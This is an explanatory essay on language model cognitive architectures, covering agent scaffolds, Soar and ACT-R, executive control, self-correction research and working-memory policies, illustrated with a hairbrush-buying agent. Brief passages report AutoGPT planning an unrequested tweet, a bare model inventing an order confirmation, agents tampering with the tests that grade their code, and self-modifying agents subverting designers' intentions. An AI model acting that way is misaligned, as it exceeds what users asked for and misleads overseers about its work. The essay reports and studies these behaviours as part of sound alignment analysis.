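# LLM cognitive architectures: how memory and control scaffolding extend language models, and what this means for alignment

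## What a language model lacks on its own and what a cognitive architecture adds

A language model cognitive architecture (LMCA) is a computer system in which ordinary program code calls a large language model repeatedly to pursue a goal over many steps. The code supplies what a single call lacks: a lasting goal, checks on the work so far, access to tools such as web search, and records of past experience. Seth Herd introduced the term in April 2023, adapting it from a 2021 book by David Shapiro. Herd had built neural network models of brain function for about 23 years before turning to AI alignment, the problem of making the goals of advanced AI systems agree with humanity's.

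LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture* page, a reference entry on the forum where Herd published, lists "language model agent" and "scaffold agent" as other names. Herd made the last edit, in September 2024, so the entry is not independent of him. The best-known example of such an agent is AutoGPT, a 2023 program that broke a user's goal into subgoals and worked through them. The word "agent" stresses the pursuit of goals, while "cognitive architecture" stresses the parts around the model and refers back to decades of research that tried to build whole minds out of memory, control and action components.

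### One call to a model

A language model is a trained network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed after release. Given some text, the network computes *P*(next token | all tokens so far), a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" are likely. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the continuation is complete.

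The context window is the text that a model can use in one call. Apart from randomness in token sampling, everything in the answer comes from the model's weights or from this window. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless", meaning that nothing persists from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the program around it resends the earlier messages with each new one.

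A model can still do some work within a single call. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so earlier steps can inform later ones. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action. Early users obtained it by asking for it in the prompt. Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs during training, to produce reasoning models that write long chains of thought without being asked. A reasoning model can try one approach, find an error and switch to another before it answers. When the call ends, though, the chain of thought is lost with everything else unless some code saves it.

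### The scaffold and its loop

That code is the scaffold, or harness. It decides what text goes into each call, which tools the model can use and what survives between calls. The simplest scaffolds run a fixed sequence. Sumers and colleagues write one of them, self-critique, as a string that grows with each call, where Q is a question, A an answer and C a criticism:

Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A

The model answers in the first call, criticises its answer in the second, and uses that criticism to write a new answer in the third. The programmer sets the order in advance, and the model receives no information from the outside world between calls.

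An agent's scaffold runs a loop instead:

1. The code assembles a context from a template, the goal, recent events and any stored records that seem relevant.
2. It calls the model.
3. It reads an action out of the model's text, such as a search query or a command, and carries it out.
4. It stores the result, so that the next context can include it.

The loop repeats until the model's output signals that the task is finished or the code reaches a limit. A language model agent is a model and its scaffold running this loop. ReAct, a design from 2022, is close to the simplest possible agent. In each round, the model writes one piece of reasoning and takes one action, and it has no memory beyond the current task.

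### Herd's claim of April 2023

Herd compared a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic language but no goals to direct their actions, no executive control, no episodic memory and no senses. Executive control means directing one's own thinking by setting subgoals, checking results, shifting attention and deciding when to think longer or stop. Episodic memory is memory of particular past experiences. Herd pointed out that in ordinary use, the user supplies the executive control by writing a prompt with an aim in mind, judging the output and trying again if it falls short.

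He claimed that code can perform these functions, and that early programs already did so in crude form. He also expected the parts to strengthen one another, because a record of past failures is more useful to a system that can detect when it is failing. Agents might therefore gain abilities without much larger models. And since writing a scaffold costs far less than training a model, individuals and small companies could contribute. An LMCA receives its goals in ordinary language and does much of its reasoning in that language. Herd thought this would make it easier to align than other kinds of advanced AI, an idea he called natural language alignment.

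Herd cautioned that calls to the best models are slow and expensive, and that a system that thinks in loops makes many of them. This might hold the approach back or push developers towards designs that run many processes in parallel or reason in something other than readable language. Such designs could keep the gain in ability but lose much of the gain in safety. He also thought it possible that enough of the parts would fail, for fundamental reasons, for the continued growth of large models to overtake the approach.

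Herd wrote that a language model alone must make a decision in a single forward pass (one run of the network) and cannot choose to predict outcomes first. This was already imprecise in 2023, since a written chain of thought gives the network one pass per token, and it is less accurate now that reasoning models compare options at length within a call. On his LessWrong profile, as of September 2026, he more mildly compares language models to humans with no episodic memory for their experiences and "very little executive function". The point about memory has held up better, because a model with fixed weights and no scaffolding still keeps no memory of a call after it ends.

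### ACT-R and Soar

Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, defines a cognitive architecture as an intelligent agent's task-independent memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces. The same architecture must support both mental arithmetic and flying a plane, with only the knowledge in it changing. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, argued that because one mind produces all of a person's behaviour, separate theories of memory, vision and choice leave out how these work together.

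ACT-R and Soar, the two architectures that matter most here, both store know-how as production rules, each with a condition and an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.

ACT-R's main purpose is to model human behaviour. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a set of modules for vision, hand movement, factual memory and current goals. Each module works largely by itself, and the rest of the system can access only what is in its buffer, a small slot that holds one item at a time. When ACT-R adds 3 + 4, the goal buffer holds the problem. A rule that matches this pattern fires and requests a fact from memory. The memory module then places "3 + 4 = 7" in its own buffer, and a different rule matches the new pattern and writes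 down the answer. Only one rule fires per cycle of about 50 milliseconds. When several rules match, ACT-R favours those with higher utility, a number that it adjusts according to past reward. Anderson and colleagues locate this selection in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

Soar is designed mainly for building general AI agents. It acts by choosing operators, which are possible next steps. Some rules propose operators, others rank them, and the system picks one and applies it. Soar reaches an impasse when no operator is proposed, when nothing separates several proposed operators, or when it lacks the knowledge to carry out the chosen one. It then opens a substate, a subproblem for resolving the impasse. If the choice is between two roads, for example, it might work through where each one leads. Once it has an answer, it closes the substate and combines the reasoning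 that led there into a new rule. The next time the same conditions hold, that rule fires immediately and prevents the impasse. This kind of learning is called chunking in Soar, whereas a chunk in ACT-R is an item of information in a buffer or in memory.

These systems were used in robotics, military simulation and tutoring software, but AI researchers gradually lost interest in them. Sumers and colleagues say this happened because the systems worked only in domains that logical statements could describe, and because they needed many handwritten rules.

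### A language model in the rule selector's place

A language model eases both difficulties, and Herd's proposal connects it to the older work. He explained the proposal with a diagram of a hybrid of ACT-R and a neural network that he had helped to build. He replaced its central component, which matches rules against the buffers and picks one, with a language model. The prompt takes the place of the buffers, and the model's output specifies the next action, which may be a move in the outside world or a further step of thought. He added that a language model can do much more than a rule matcher because it responds to the meaning of a situation and can reason about it.

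Sumers and colleagues reach a similar view mathematically. A production rule rewrites one string as another. A language model turns a prompt X into X Y, where Y is a continuation sampled from *P*(Y | X), so it behaves like an enormous production system with probabilities in place of fixed rules. Nobody has to write those rules, and they cover situations that no programmer foresaw. However, nobody can read billions of weights the way they can read the thermostat's rule, and the same prompt may lead to different actions on different runs.

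The exchange also removes some mechanisms. ACT-R adjusts its utilities in response to reward, whereas a model with fixed weights keeps the preferences it learned in training, and experience can change its choices only by changing the prompt. Soar registers an impasse when it doesn't know how to proceed. A language model produces a continuation whether or not it has good grounds for one, so designers have to add a way to detect when the agent is stuck.

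In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten historical architectures with eight general agent frameworks and forty-two more specialised systems to see how many of the older mechanisms have returned. Agents now have many memory stores, tools and control loops, and some specialised systems learn what to remember or how to recover from errors. None of the agent systems reviewed has Soar's full process, in which a specific type of failure creates a protected subproblem and solving it produces a reusable rule. Retrying after an error, or writing a reflection on it, reproduces only part of this process. The ratings are provisional and come from a single coder, and Fan and Lan do not claim that adding the missing mechanisms would improve agents' performance.

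### Four kinds of memory and a cycle of decisions

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* presents a framework, CoALA, that describes language agents using terms from older research on cognitive architectures. Its division of memory closely follows Soar's.

| Memory | In Soar | In a language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Current situation, goals, intermediate results | Information for the current task, from which the code builds each prompt |
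| Episodic | Snapshots of earlier states of working memory | Records of earlier events and attempts |
| Semantic | Facts about the world | Facts about the world and the agent, such as a manual or a catalogue |
| Procedural | Rules | The model's weights and the agent's code |

Three of the agent's four kinds of action operate on these stores. Retrieval copies something from a long-term store into working memory, reasoning turns the contents of working memory into new contents, and learning writes to a long-term store. The fourth, which Sumers and colleagues call grounding, interacts with something outside the agent, such as a website, a robot arm or a person. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then repeats the cycle. Many designs skip stages. ReAct, for example, proposes a single action and takes it. SayCan, a kitchen robot, scores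 every skill on a fixed list of 551. Tree of Thoughts, a method for puzzles, proposes several partial solutions, scores them and can backtrack from a bad one.

CoALA is a framework for describing agents, and it offers no experimental evidence that an agent with every component outperforms one with fewer. Later papers have also found gaps in the description. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but objects that it doesn't give facts and experiences different rules for updating or forgetting. The paper argues that facts should stand until better evidence replaces them, while experiences should fade unless they become lasting habits. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) finds that procedural memory has received the least explicit treatment, with skills left in the model's weights or scattered across prompts and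 scripts, though this finding also supports the paper's case for its own procedural memory. Caution may be warranted here, since Sumers and colleagues warn that an agent that rewrites its own procedures can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. They consider this much riskier than adding facts or episodes.

They also approached Herd's worry about large models from the other direction, asking what would remain of the framework if a future model could list actions, simulate their results and hold its whole history in one very long context. They thought this unlikely in the near term. Reasoning models have since made part of it possible, because they can propose and evaluate actions within a chain of thought. The border between model and scaffold can therefore shift, and a component that helps one generation of models may add little to the next.

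### Ordering a hairbrush

Herd used an attempt to order a hairbrush to show how the parts work together. Suppose a user wants one for under fifteen dollars from a particular online shop.

A bare model asked to buy a brush returns only text, which might be advice on choosing one, a statement that it cannot place orders, or even an invented confirmation number. No order reaches the shop, because no code turns the text into a purchase. The user can still buy a brush by searching the shop, pasting in the results, asking for a recommendation, asking again if it costs too much, and paying. A reasoning model would probably weigh the options more carefully, but the user would still have to keep track of the goal, check the results and decide what to do next. If the user wants a second brush a month later, the model has no memory of the first purchase.

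In an agent, the first prompt contains the request, the price limit and a list of actions that the code can carry out. The model proposes a search for "hairbrush". The code runs it, gets no results and adds that outcome to the next prompt. A crude agent might repeat the same search indefinitely. In Herd's version, the code makes an extra call to identify which part of the task is causing the difficulty. The answer is that the problem is finding the item, not paying for it, and the code uses this to search episodic memory. That search can then retrieve earlier cases in which a product was listed under another name, and skip cases in which a payment failed. One record might show that this shop lists combs under "styling tools". With that record in its prompt, the model proposes that category, and the code finds three brushes there.

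In the next stage, evaluation, the hairbrush agent compares the three brushes with the price limit and past orders. It then selects one, asks the user to confirm, pays, and stores a record of what worked. Sumers and colleagues sketch a shopping assistant much like this one. It can read a catalogue but not change it, can read and add to each customer's purchase history, and explicitly checks whether the search results will satisfy the customer.

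The agent's stored note resembles Soar's new rule but is weaker. Soar's rule fires whenever its conditions hold, while the note helps only if a later search finds it and the model uses it well. The added steps can introduce errors. The model that proposed a brush may also be the one that judges it, and a false note that the shop sells no hairbrushes could mislead the model on every later order. One request now takes a series of paid calls.

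This arrangement has advantages for control because the goal, the price limit and the proposals are all written in plain language that the user can read and change. But the agent's own notes are also in plain language, and they enter later prompts alongside the user's instructions. Herd's claim therefore leaves two empirical questions open: how much ability the added parts supply beyond what a better model would provide without them, and whether the resulting system, with its readable goals and growing memory, is easier or harder to align than the model at its centre.

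## Executive control: subgoals, checking and deciding when to think longer

Executive control, one of the abilities that Herd proposed to supply with code, is deciding how the work proceeds: which subgoal to take next, whether an attempt succeeded, whether the agent is repeating itself, when to return to the main goal after a detour, and whether more thought is worth the time. For example, searching a shop is part of the hairbrush agent's work, while concluding that a fourth identical search would be pointless is executive control.

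A person using a chatbot sets the subgoals, checks the output and decides how much time each step deserves. Suppose a traveller uses one to plan a week's trip. She settles the flights before the hotels, because the hotel dates depend on them. She reads the suggested itinerary and sees that it puts two distant cities on the same afternoon. When the third rewrite repeats the mistake, she stops asking for rewrites and pastes in a train timetable. She cuts short a digression about local food because she hasn't found a hotel yet. She spends an hour on the flights, which she can't refund, and a minute on the museum. When an agent works alone, these decisions have to come from its code, from extra calls to the model, or from habits the model learned in training.

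### Writing a plan and following one

Language models write plans easily because their training text is full of to-do lists and project outlines, so a plan in the output is weak evidence of executive control. A plan that changes what the agent does next is better evidence. If an agent writes "check the price before paying", it has control to the extent that a price above the limit stops the payment.

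Herd made a similar distinction in 2023. He noted that models behave as if they follow goals and check their logic, but that people also do this automatically in tasks they have practised. He doubted that models had an equivalent of stopping to think or deliberately refocusing, though he thought they probably had some limited executive function.

Later measurements give another reason for caution about written deliberation, because a long passage that appears to weigh the options may come after the choice last changed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked, at successive points in an agent's reasoning, which action it would most probably choose if it had to answer at once. The preferred action stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through. In 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement,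 by a median of 523 tokens. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that answers, including wrong ones, also stabilise before the model writes them. The remaining reasoning may still be useful, because preferences firm up gradually and some change late.

### AutoGPT's loop

AutoGPT appeared at the end of March 2023 and had a crude version of most of these functions. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces its main prompt and follows a run by hand, with GPT-4 as the model. The goal was to write a short story about flowers. Each cycle worked like this:

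1. The code filled in a template with the agent's role, its goals, limits such as "No user assistance", and twenty commands, including web search, writing a file, starting a helper agent and sending a tweet. The template also told the model to criticise its own behaviour constantly.
2. The code added the recent history and any stored events that seemed relevant, and asked for the next command.
3. The model replied in a fixed format with a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a self-criticism, a summary for the user and one command.
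4. The code ran the command and saved both the reply and the result. As *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) points out, the model's thoughts in one cycle thus became input to the next.
5. The cycle repeated until the model chose the command "task_complete".

The model's first plan was to research the meanings of flowers, list some ideas, choose one, write and edit a draft, generate a cover image and tweet the result. The user had asked for neither an image nor a tweet. The first command searched the web for flower meanings. The second started a helper agent to think of story ideas but didn't give it the search results, so the post's author had to add a field for them.

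Later, the model had to choose from a list of rated ideas. In its self-criticism, it wrote that it should not be swayed by the ratings alone. This looked like executive control, but the model ignored it in the same reply, where its command was a short Python program that picked the highest-rated idea and broke ties by the length of the explanation.

The post concludes that the helper agents were unnecessary, and reports that removing them cut the number of model calls roughly in half. It also expresses doubt that the criticism field was needed, although removing the reasoning field caused problems. This was one person's experience with a few tasks, but it suggests that some of AutoGPT's apparent self-management served no practical purpose.

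### Repetition and distraction

AutoGPT often failed by repeating itself or straying from its task. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) reported that it got stuck in loops and could not detect when it was looping or had left its task. Loops were familiar enough that *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) made them one of the standard conditions for ending a run.

A loop can start when a command fails and the next prompt is almost the same as the last one, because the model's most likely reply is then almost the same too. Each repetition becomes part of the text the model continues. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in a review of earlier work, describes such loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape, and notes that they persist in new forms in reasoning models. AutoGPT may have made this worse, since its code put each reply into the next prompt twice, according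 to the forum post.

Psychologists call it perseveration when someone keeps repeating an unhelpful action, and detecting this is a known part of human executive function. Herd also compared AutoGPT's distraction with that of people who have damage to the prefrontal cortex or basal ganglia. These patients can keep much of their language and knowledge while losing the ability to organise what they do. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but it doesn't show that the causes are alike. AutoGPT never had the control circuit that these patients have lost, and a programmer can add one. Herd suggested an extra call asking the model whether the recent past seemed repetitive, and regular reminders of the long-term goal.

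Newer agents still fail in these ways. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a web agent had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It calculated the new price correctly but, instead of saving it, kept reducing the price until step 30. Other agents treated unfinished steps as complete. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often agents made the same tool call, with identical arguments, at least three times in a row. One anonymised model did so in 12.4% of its samples. At turn 71, a different model was still repeating that it would give up.

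*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual safeguards. The code can limit the number of steps, count identical calls within a recent window, or step in when the agent's state hasn't changed for some time. None of these would catch the price error early. The agent presumably entered a different number with each cut and so changed the state of the page, which made it seem to be making progress. A checker could catch the mistake only by comparing the page with the instruction, which asked for one reduction.

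*CANDID* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer screen, combines a rule that takes little compute with a call to the model. The rule looks for repeated actions near the same point on the screen, repeated scrolling or waiting, identical typing, and cycles among a few actions. If it finds any of these, a prompt asks the model to judge whether the proposed action would continue a loop without progress. The code leaves the rule's evidence out of this prompt to avoid biasing the answer. This check resembles Herd's question about repetition, but a rule triggers it.

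### Criticising and revising

Judging whether an answer is right is usually harder than spotting a repeated command. Criticise-and-revise prompting leaves this judgement to the model, which answers, criticises its answer and writes a new one in a fixed sequence. Herd cited an early version, Recursive Criticism and Improvement, as evidence that even simple executive control improves results. Reflexion, another early method, saves the model's criticisms as memories for later attempts.

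*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning without outside feedback. It also argued that researchers should compare self-correction with other ways of using several responses, such as majority voting. Otherwise, a method that makes three calls may look better than a single answer only because it makes more calls.

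*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models were poor at finding errors but could correct them once shown where they were. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), summarising this early work, adds that the revised answers were often worse than the originals. Asking a model to find the errors in an answer implies that there are some, so the model may change a correct answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that accuracy also falls when a user merely challenges the model's answer.

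Outside feedback helps because it gives the model new information. If a program crashes, the error message narrows down what went wrong, and a search engine or calculator can reveal a false statement. A model that rereads its own proof has only the same text and the same weights, so whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to miss it. Self-criticism can still work when an error is easier to recognise than to avoid.

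Research on reasoning models has since made the picture more favourable, though not uniformly so. Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, summarised several studies from 2025. (He says that GPT-5.2 drafted this part from a detailed conversation, and that he then rewrote almost all of it.)

Double-Checker found that, by default, reasoning models often fail to produce informative criticism and repeat the same error. A modest amount of training on criticism, combined with a structured revision loop, greatly improved their performance on difficult mathematics. Socratic Self-Refine breaks a solution into small questions and answers and checks each one. It outperformed both plain chain of thought and ordinary self-revision, including with GPT-5. Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning repeatedly used simple prompts to make a model criticise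 its answer and retry, then took a vote over the last few answers. It solved some problems that a single attempt and ordinary voting could not, but sometimes used millions of tokens on one problem.

So the 2023 finding no longer holds for language models in general. The successes depend on training, checking small steps, or a lot of computation, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. Replying to a comment on his essay, Herd wrote that models still combine separate lines of thought badly and tend to accept the second one even when it's worse.

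### What a checker is worth over a hundred steps

Checking becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 98% of the time. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Now add a checker that catches a fraction *c* of errors, followed by one retry that succeeds with probability *r*. If *p* is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, the chance for each step becomes

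*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

With *p* = 0.98, *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.98, this is 0.9957, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 65%. But a retry may fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If retries succeed only 30% of the time, the chance of completing all 100 steps is about 22%.

| Errors caught | Retry succeeds | Each step succeeds | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
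| No checker | – | 98.00% | 13% |
| 80% | 98% | 99.57% | 65% |
| 80% | 30% | 98.48% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 98.60% | 24% |

With poor retries, replacing the 80% checker with a perfect one only raises the chance of finishing from 21.6% to 24.4%. The agent gains more by trying something different after a failure than by detecting failures more reliably.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that the agent gets one retry per error, that any uncaught error ruins the task, and that the checker never rejects a good step. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of good steps, and the agent redid them with 98% success, the 65% would fall to about 59%. Success rates on real tasks could be higher, because an agent can sometimes repair an early error later, or lower, because a single early error can also spread through the steps that follow, as *Agentic Artificial Intelligence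 (AI)* (2026) warns.

### Deciding whether to think again

Every check takes time and money, so an agent also needs a way to decide how much to think. Herd pointed to circuits in the basal ganglia that can hold back an action when its expected reward and its risk are both high, which gives the rest of the brain time to improve its estimates. As an example of how code might do something similar, he proposed a threshold rule. Let *R* be the expected reward of an option, *K* its risk and *T* the time pressure. On one reading, the rule is:

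1. If *R* − *K* + *T* is below 5, predict the outcome again and update *R* and *K*.
2. If *R* − *K* − *T* is still below 5, turn to a different option.
3. Otherwise, choose this option.
4. If *T* ever exceeds 10, store the estimates in episodic memory, return to the parent goal and look for a plan that doesn't need this decision.

Suppose the hairbrush agent is considering an eight-dollar brush with no reviews, and the model estimates *R* = 6, *K* = 4 and *T* = 1. The first test gives 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the agent thinks again. It reads the returns policy, finds that returns are free, and lowers *K* to 2. The second test gives 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, which is too low to buy, so the agent considers a thirteen-dollar brush of a type the customer has bought before. This brush has *R* = 8 and *K* = 1, and *T* has risen to 2. The first test gives 9, so the agent does not need to predict any further. The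 second gives exactly 5, and the agent buys the brush.

The numbers 5 and 10, the scales and the equal weights are arbitrary. The estimates come from a model's verbal judgement, which may be unreliable. Time pressure shortens the examination of each option, as expected, but oddly it also raises the standard an option must meet, whereas people in a hurry usually settle for less. If *T* had been 4 for the second brush, the agent would have rejected it and kept shopping.

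A deeper problem is that the rule measures how good an option looks rather than whether more thought could change the agent's choice. The agent would reconsider a brush with *R* = 1 and *K* = 9, though more thought could hardly make it a good choice. Herd admitted that the rule was probably arbitrary, but thought that people make complex decisions in a similar way, having learned many of the component decisions over a lifetime. The criticism doesn't undermine the general design, in which thinking longer is an action that uses resources and has a stopping condition.

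A model's internal states may provide a better signal than a verbal estimate. According to Herd's 2026 essay, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of reasoning models and could predict whether an answer was correct. An external controller could use this signal to stop the reasoning early and save tokens without losing accuracy, although the classifiers did not transfer very well between topics. The models themselves seem to make little use of such information. In AbstentionBench, a test with unanswerable and underspecified questions, reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their chain of thought and then answered confidently. In *Know When to Trust the Skill*, Unlu (2026) likewise attributes "overthinking" in tool-using agents to a lack of control over their own reasoning, and offers a preliminary framework that replaces a single confidence score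 with several.

### Commitments and types of failure

Older cognitive architectures, such as the belief–desire–intention (BDI) family, specified some of these control decisions more exactly than most language model agents do. In Fan and Lan's description, a BDI agent's beliefs and desires generate options, and the agent turns some of these into intentions. It keeps each intention until a stated condition is met, then reconsiders it. This stops the agent from reconsidering its plan at every step or following it after the reasons for it no longer hold.

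In a BDI version of the hairbrush agent, the intention might be to buy the thirteen-dollar brush. The code would make the agent reconsider if the brush went out of stock, the total rose above fifteen dollars or the user changed the request, but not if the agent saw an advertisement for a comb. In a typical language model agent, the plan is only text in the prompt, so the model can abandon it on any call for no stated reason, or keep following it when it should stop.

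Each of Soar's three types of impasse calls for a different remedy: proposing options, comparing them, or finding out how to carry out the chosen one. A general command to "reflect and try again" leaves the model to work out which remedy applies. As the reliability figures above show, a retry helps little unless it addresses the cause of the failure. MIDCA, another older architecture, goes further by adding a second cycle that inspects the record of the agent's reasoning, diagnoses what failed and changes the method of reasoning. This gives its monitoring control over the agent's reasoning, which AutoGPT's self-criticism lacked.

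Some recent systems combine belief-desire-intention (BDI) control with a language model, and others have explicit triggers for recovering from errors or asking for help. But among the systems they had reviewed by July 2026, Fan and Lan found none that combined lasting intentions, and conditions for reconsidering them, with the ability to change method during a run. They also found none that fully linked uncertainty to decisions about how much effort to spend, when to interrupt and when to stop.

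### Settling too early

An agent can also commit to an interpretation too soon. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) call a commitment premature when it comes early enough to shut out evidence that should change the interpretation. The rest of the run may then look coherent while building on a mistake.

Mehta and Datta ran a ReAct agent on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which answers often require facts from several documents. The agent used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. It attempted each question ten times, with some randomness in its output, which produced 988 usable runs. At each step, Mehta and Datta recorded a hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers inside the network. They then measured how similar the hidden states were across the ten runs of the same question, and how much the number of steps varied between those runs.

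When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at step 4, the runs varied less (*r* = −0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The pattern also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. Much of it arose because runs that had retrieved similar documents had similar hidden states and behaved similarly. The relationship disappeared when Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text of what the agent had read, and it was also absent on the harder half of the questions (*r* = −0.02).

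Stability did not indicate correctness either. On 21 of the 94 questions in the main analysis, the agent gave the same answer in most runs but was nearly always wrong. The hidden states for these questions were about as similar as those for questions it answered correctly. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check.

Mehta and Datta also tried adding an instruction at step 3 to commit to a strategy. The number of steps varied 28% less than with a neutral passage of equal length, but the 15% reduction relative to the ordinary agent was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve, at 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it. They advise against general use of the instruction because it can strengthen a wrong interpretation. A monitor that compared three partial runs could predict fairly well which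 questions would produce variable behaviour. This might help identify where to gather more evidence or ask for human review.

The study measures settling, which is slightly less than its title implies. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent reject a correction it should have accepted. To show that a commitment was premature, researchers would have to give the agent contrary evidence and see whether it changed course.

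### Training models to manage their own thinking

Herd increasingly sees executive control as something to train as well as program. His February 2026 essay discusses metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). He distinguishes explicit strategies, such as telling oneself to look for errors in the setup of a maths problem, from skills that practice has made automatic. He argues that people overlook these automatic skills because they no longer notice using them. This may also explain why models lack them. Written text shows grammar directly and reasoning less directly, and it contains even less about how the writer decided what to check or when to stop.

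His main evidence is a study by Kargupta and colleagues (2025), which compared recordings of people thinking aloud with the reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more of their time thinking about strategy. Models often rechecked claims they had already verified, and as problems became less structured, they narrowed their range of strategies when they should have widened it. The models could produce the useful behaviours but often didn't without prompting. Prompting them to reason in the way that suited a problem helped in some cases but made results worse almost as often. That result makes training look more promising than a fixed set of instructions, though the study didn't test the strongest models then available.

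Herd thinks better metacognition would make models more useful for alignment research by reducing plausible but wrong output, which he calls slop. He also thinks it could help an agent catch actions that conflict with most of its training and instructions, such as tampering with the tests that grade its code. He acknowledges that the same skills would speed up AI progress in general and make a system with bad goals more competent at pursuing them.

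One commenter on the essay argued that training that rewards human approval often rewards slop, so better metacognition might improve code much more than conversation. Herd agreed that this cause of slop would remain, but expected AI systems doing people's jobs to face more pressure to be correct. Another commenter doubted that a model could integrate conflicting lines of thought well, because its weights don't change during a task and it can only reread selected text.

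A third commenter questioned how general the skills are. If a model can judge its own accuracy only on familiar subjects, as the classifier results partly suggest, its judgments will be least reliable where the agent most needs them. One commenter also questioned how important metacognition is. Some AI systems already do advanced mathematics and science with much less of it than a person of similar ability would have, so lacking it may matter far more for some tasks than for others. That commenter suggested training a model for high ability and weak metacognition to see what it can no longer do.

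## Working memory: what an agent keeps in view during a task

Executive control can act only on information that the model has in front of it. An agent that checks each price against a fifteen-dollar limit stops being able to do so once the limit drops out of its prompt. People hold such information in working memory, and the nearest counterpart in an agent is the context window. (Storing experience for use in later tasks is a separate function with its own methods.)

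An agent's context window holds far more than human working memory. *REMORY* (2026), which presents a method for compressing agents' histories, puts current agent contexts at roughly 0.2 to 1.0 million tokens, while people hold only a few chunks of information under controlled conditions. But an agent could have a long novel in view and still lack something a person would easily remember, such as the reason for its last decision. The scaffold refills the window for every call, so the agent loses that reason if the code leaves it out.

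The context window also fills up as each action adds text. When the history reaches the limit, the code shortens it, and it starts growing again. The information the agent still has late in a task depends on how the code shortens the history.

### Four policies and one hairbrush

Suppose the hairbrush agent goes through six events, and its window has room for only the last three:

1. The user asks for a brush without nylon bristles, at a total cost below $15.
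2. The shop shows a code for $2 off in a pop-up that appears only once.
3. A page called "styling tools" lists brushes at $8, $13 and $14, with $3 for delivery.
4. The $8 brush turns out to have nylon bristles. The model reasons that the $13 brush will cost $14 with delivery and the code, while the $14 brush will cost exactly $15, which is too much. Its visible reply is only "Open the $13 brush."
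5. The product page shows that the brush has natural bristles and is in stock.
6. The checkout page shows a total of $16 and an empty box for a discount code.

Truncation deletes the oldest text, so it preserves what is recent rather than what is relevant (*SemaClaw*, 2026). At the checkout, the agent no longer has the user's limit or the code, so it may pay $16. Many scaffolds repeat the goal in every prompt, which would preserve the limit. But without the code, the agent would see a total above the limit and might abandon the only brush that meets the request. It can reopen the "styling tools" page, but it can't bring back the pop-up.

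With notes, the scaffold prompts the model to write down information to keep, either in its replies or in a file. A note with the limit, the ban on nylon and the code would let the agent finish the purchase. But the model has to record the code at event 2, before it knows that the total will be too high, and the note will omit the code if it seems unimportant then.

Compaction replaces the history with a shorter state, usually a summary written by the model. A summary might read: "The user wants a non-nylon brush under $15. The $13 brush is in stock." This omits the code and turns a limit on the total into a limit on the price of the brush. *SemaClaw* warns that compaction errors are silent, that later reasoning builds on them, and that the agent can't recover once the original history is gone. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that each summary also takes an extra model call,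 which offsets part of the saving. The survey describes newer methods that train a model to manage its own context, for example by keeping only the outcome of a finished subtask. It reports that these methods shrink the active context by a factor of 3 to 10 without loss of accuracy.

With retained reasoning, the scaffold sends the model's earlier chain of thought back to it along with its visible replies. In the example, the calculation from event 4 is still in the window at the checkout, and it includes both the limit and the code. Without it, the agent would see that it had chosen the $13 brush but not why. However, chains of thought fill the window quickly and preserve mistaken ideas along with good ones. Retaining them also doesn't determine what to delete when the window is full, so the scaffold still needs truncation or compaction.

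An agent can also discard only some of its reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tests a method that scores each block of reasoning by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty as it writes, and replaces the lowest-scoring 80% of blocks with a placeholder. An agent may need its old reasoning less once the result is recorded elsewhere. For example, if the hairbrush agent had already entered the code at the checkout, it could safely forget the calculation.

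### Facts that an agent can look up again

The pop-up matters in this example because the agent can't see it twice. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this difference with short artificial tasks in which the agent saw a fact early on and later had to pick it out of ten options. In some tasks, the agent could use a lookup action to see the fact again.

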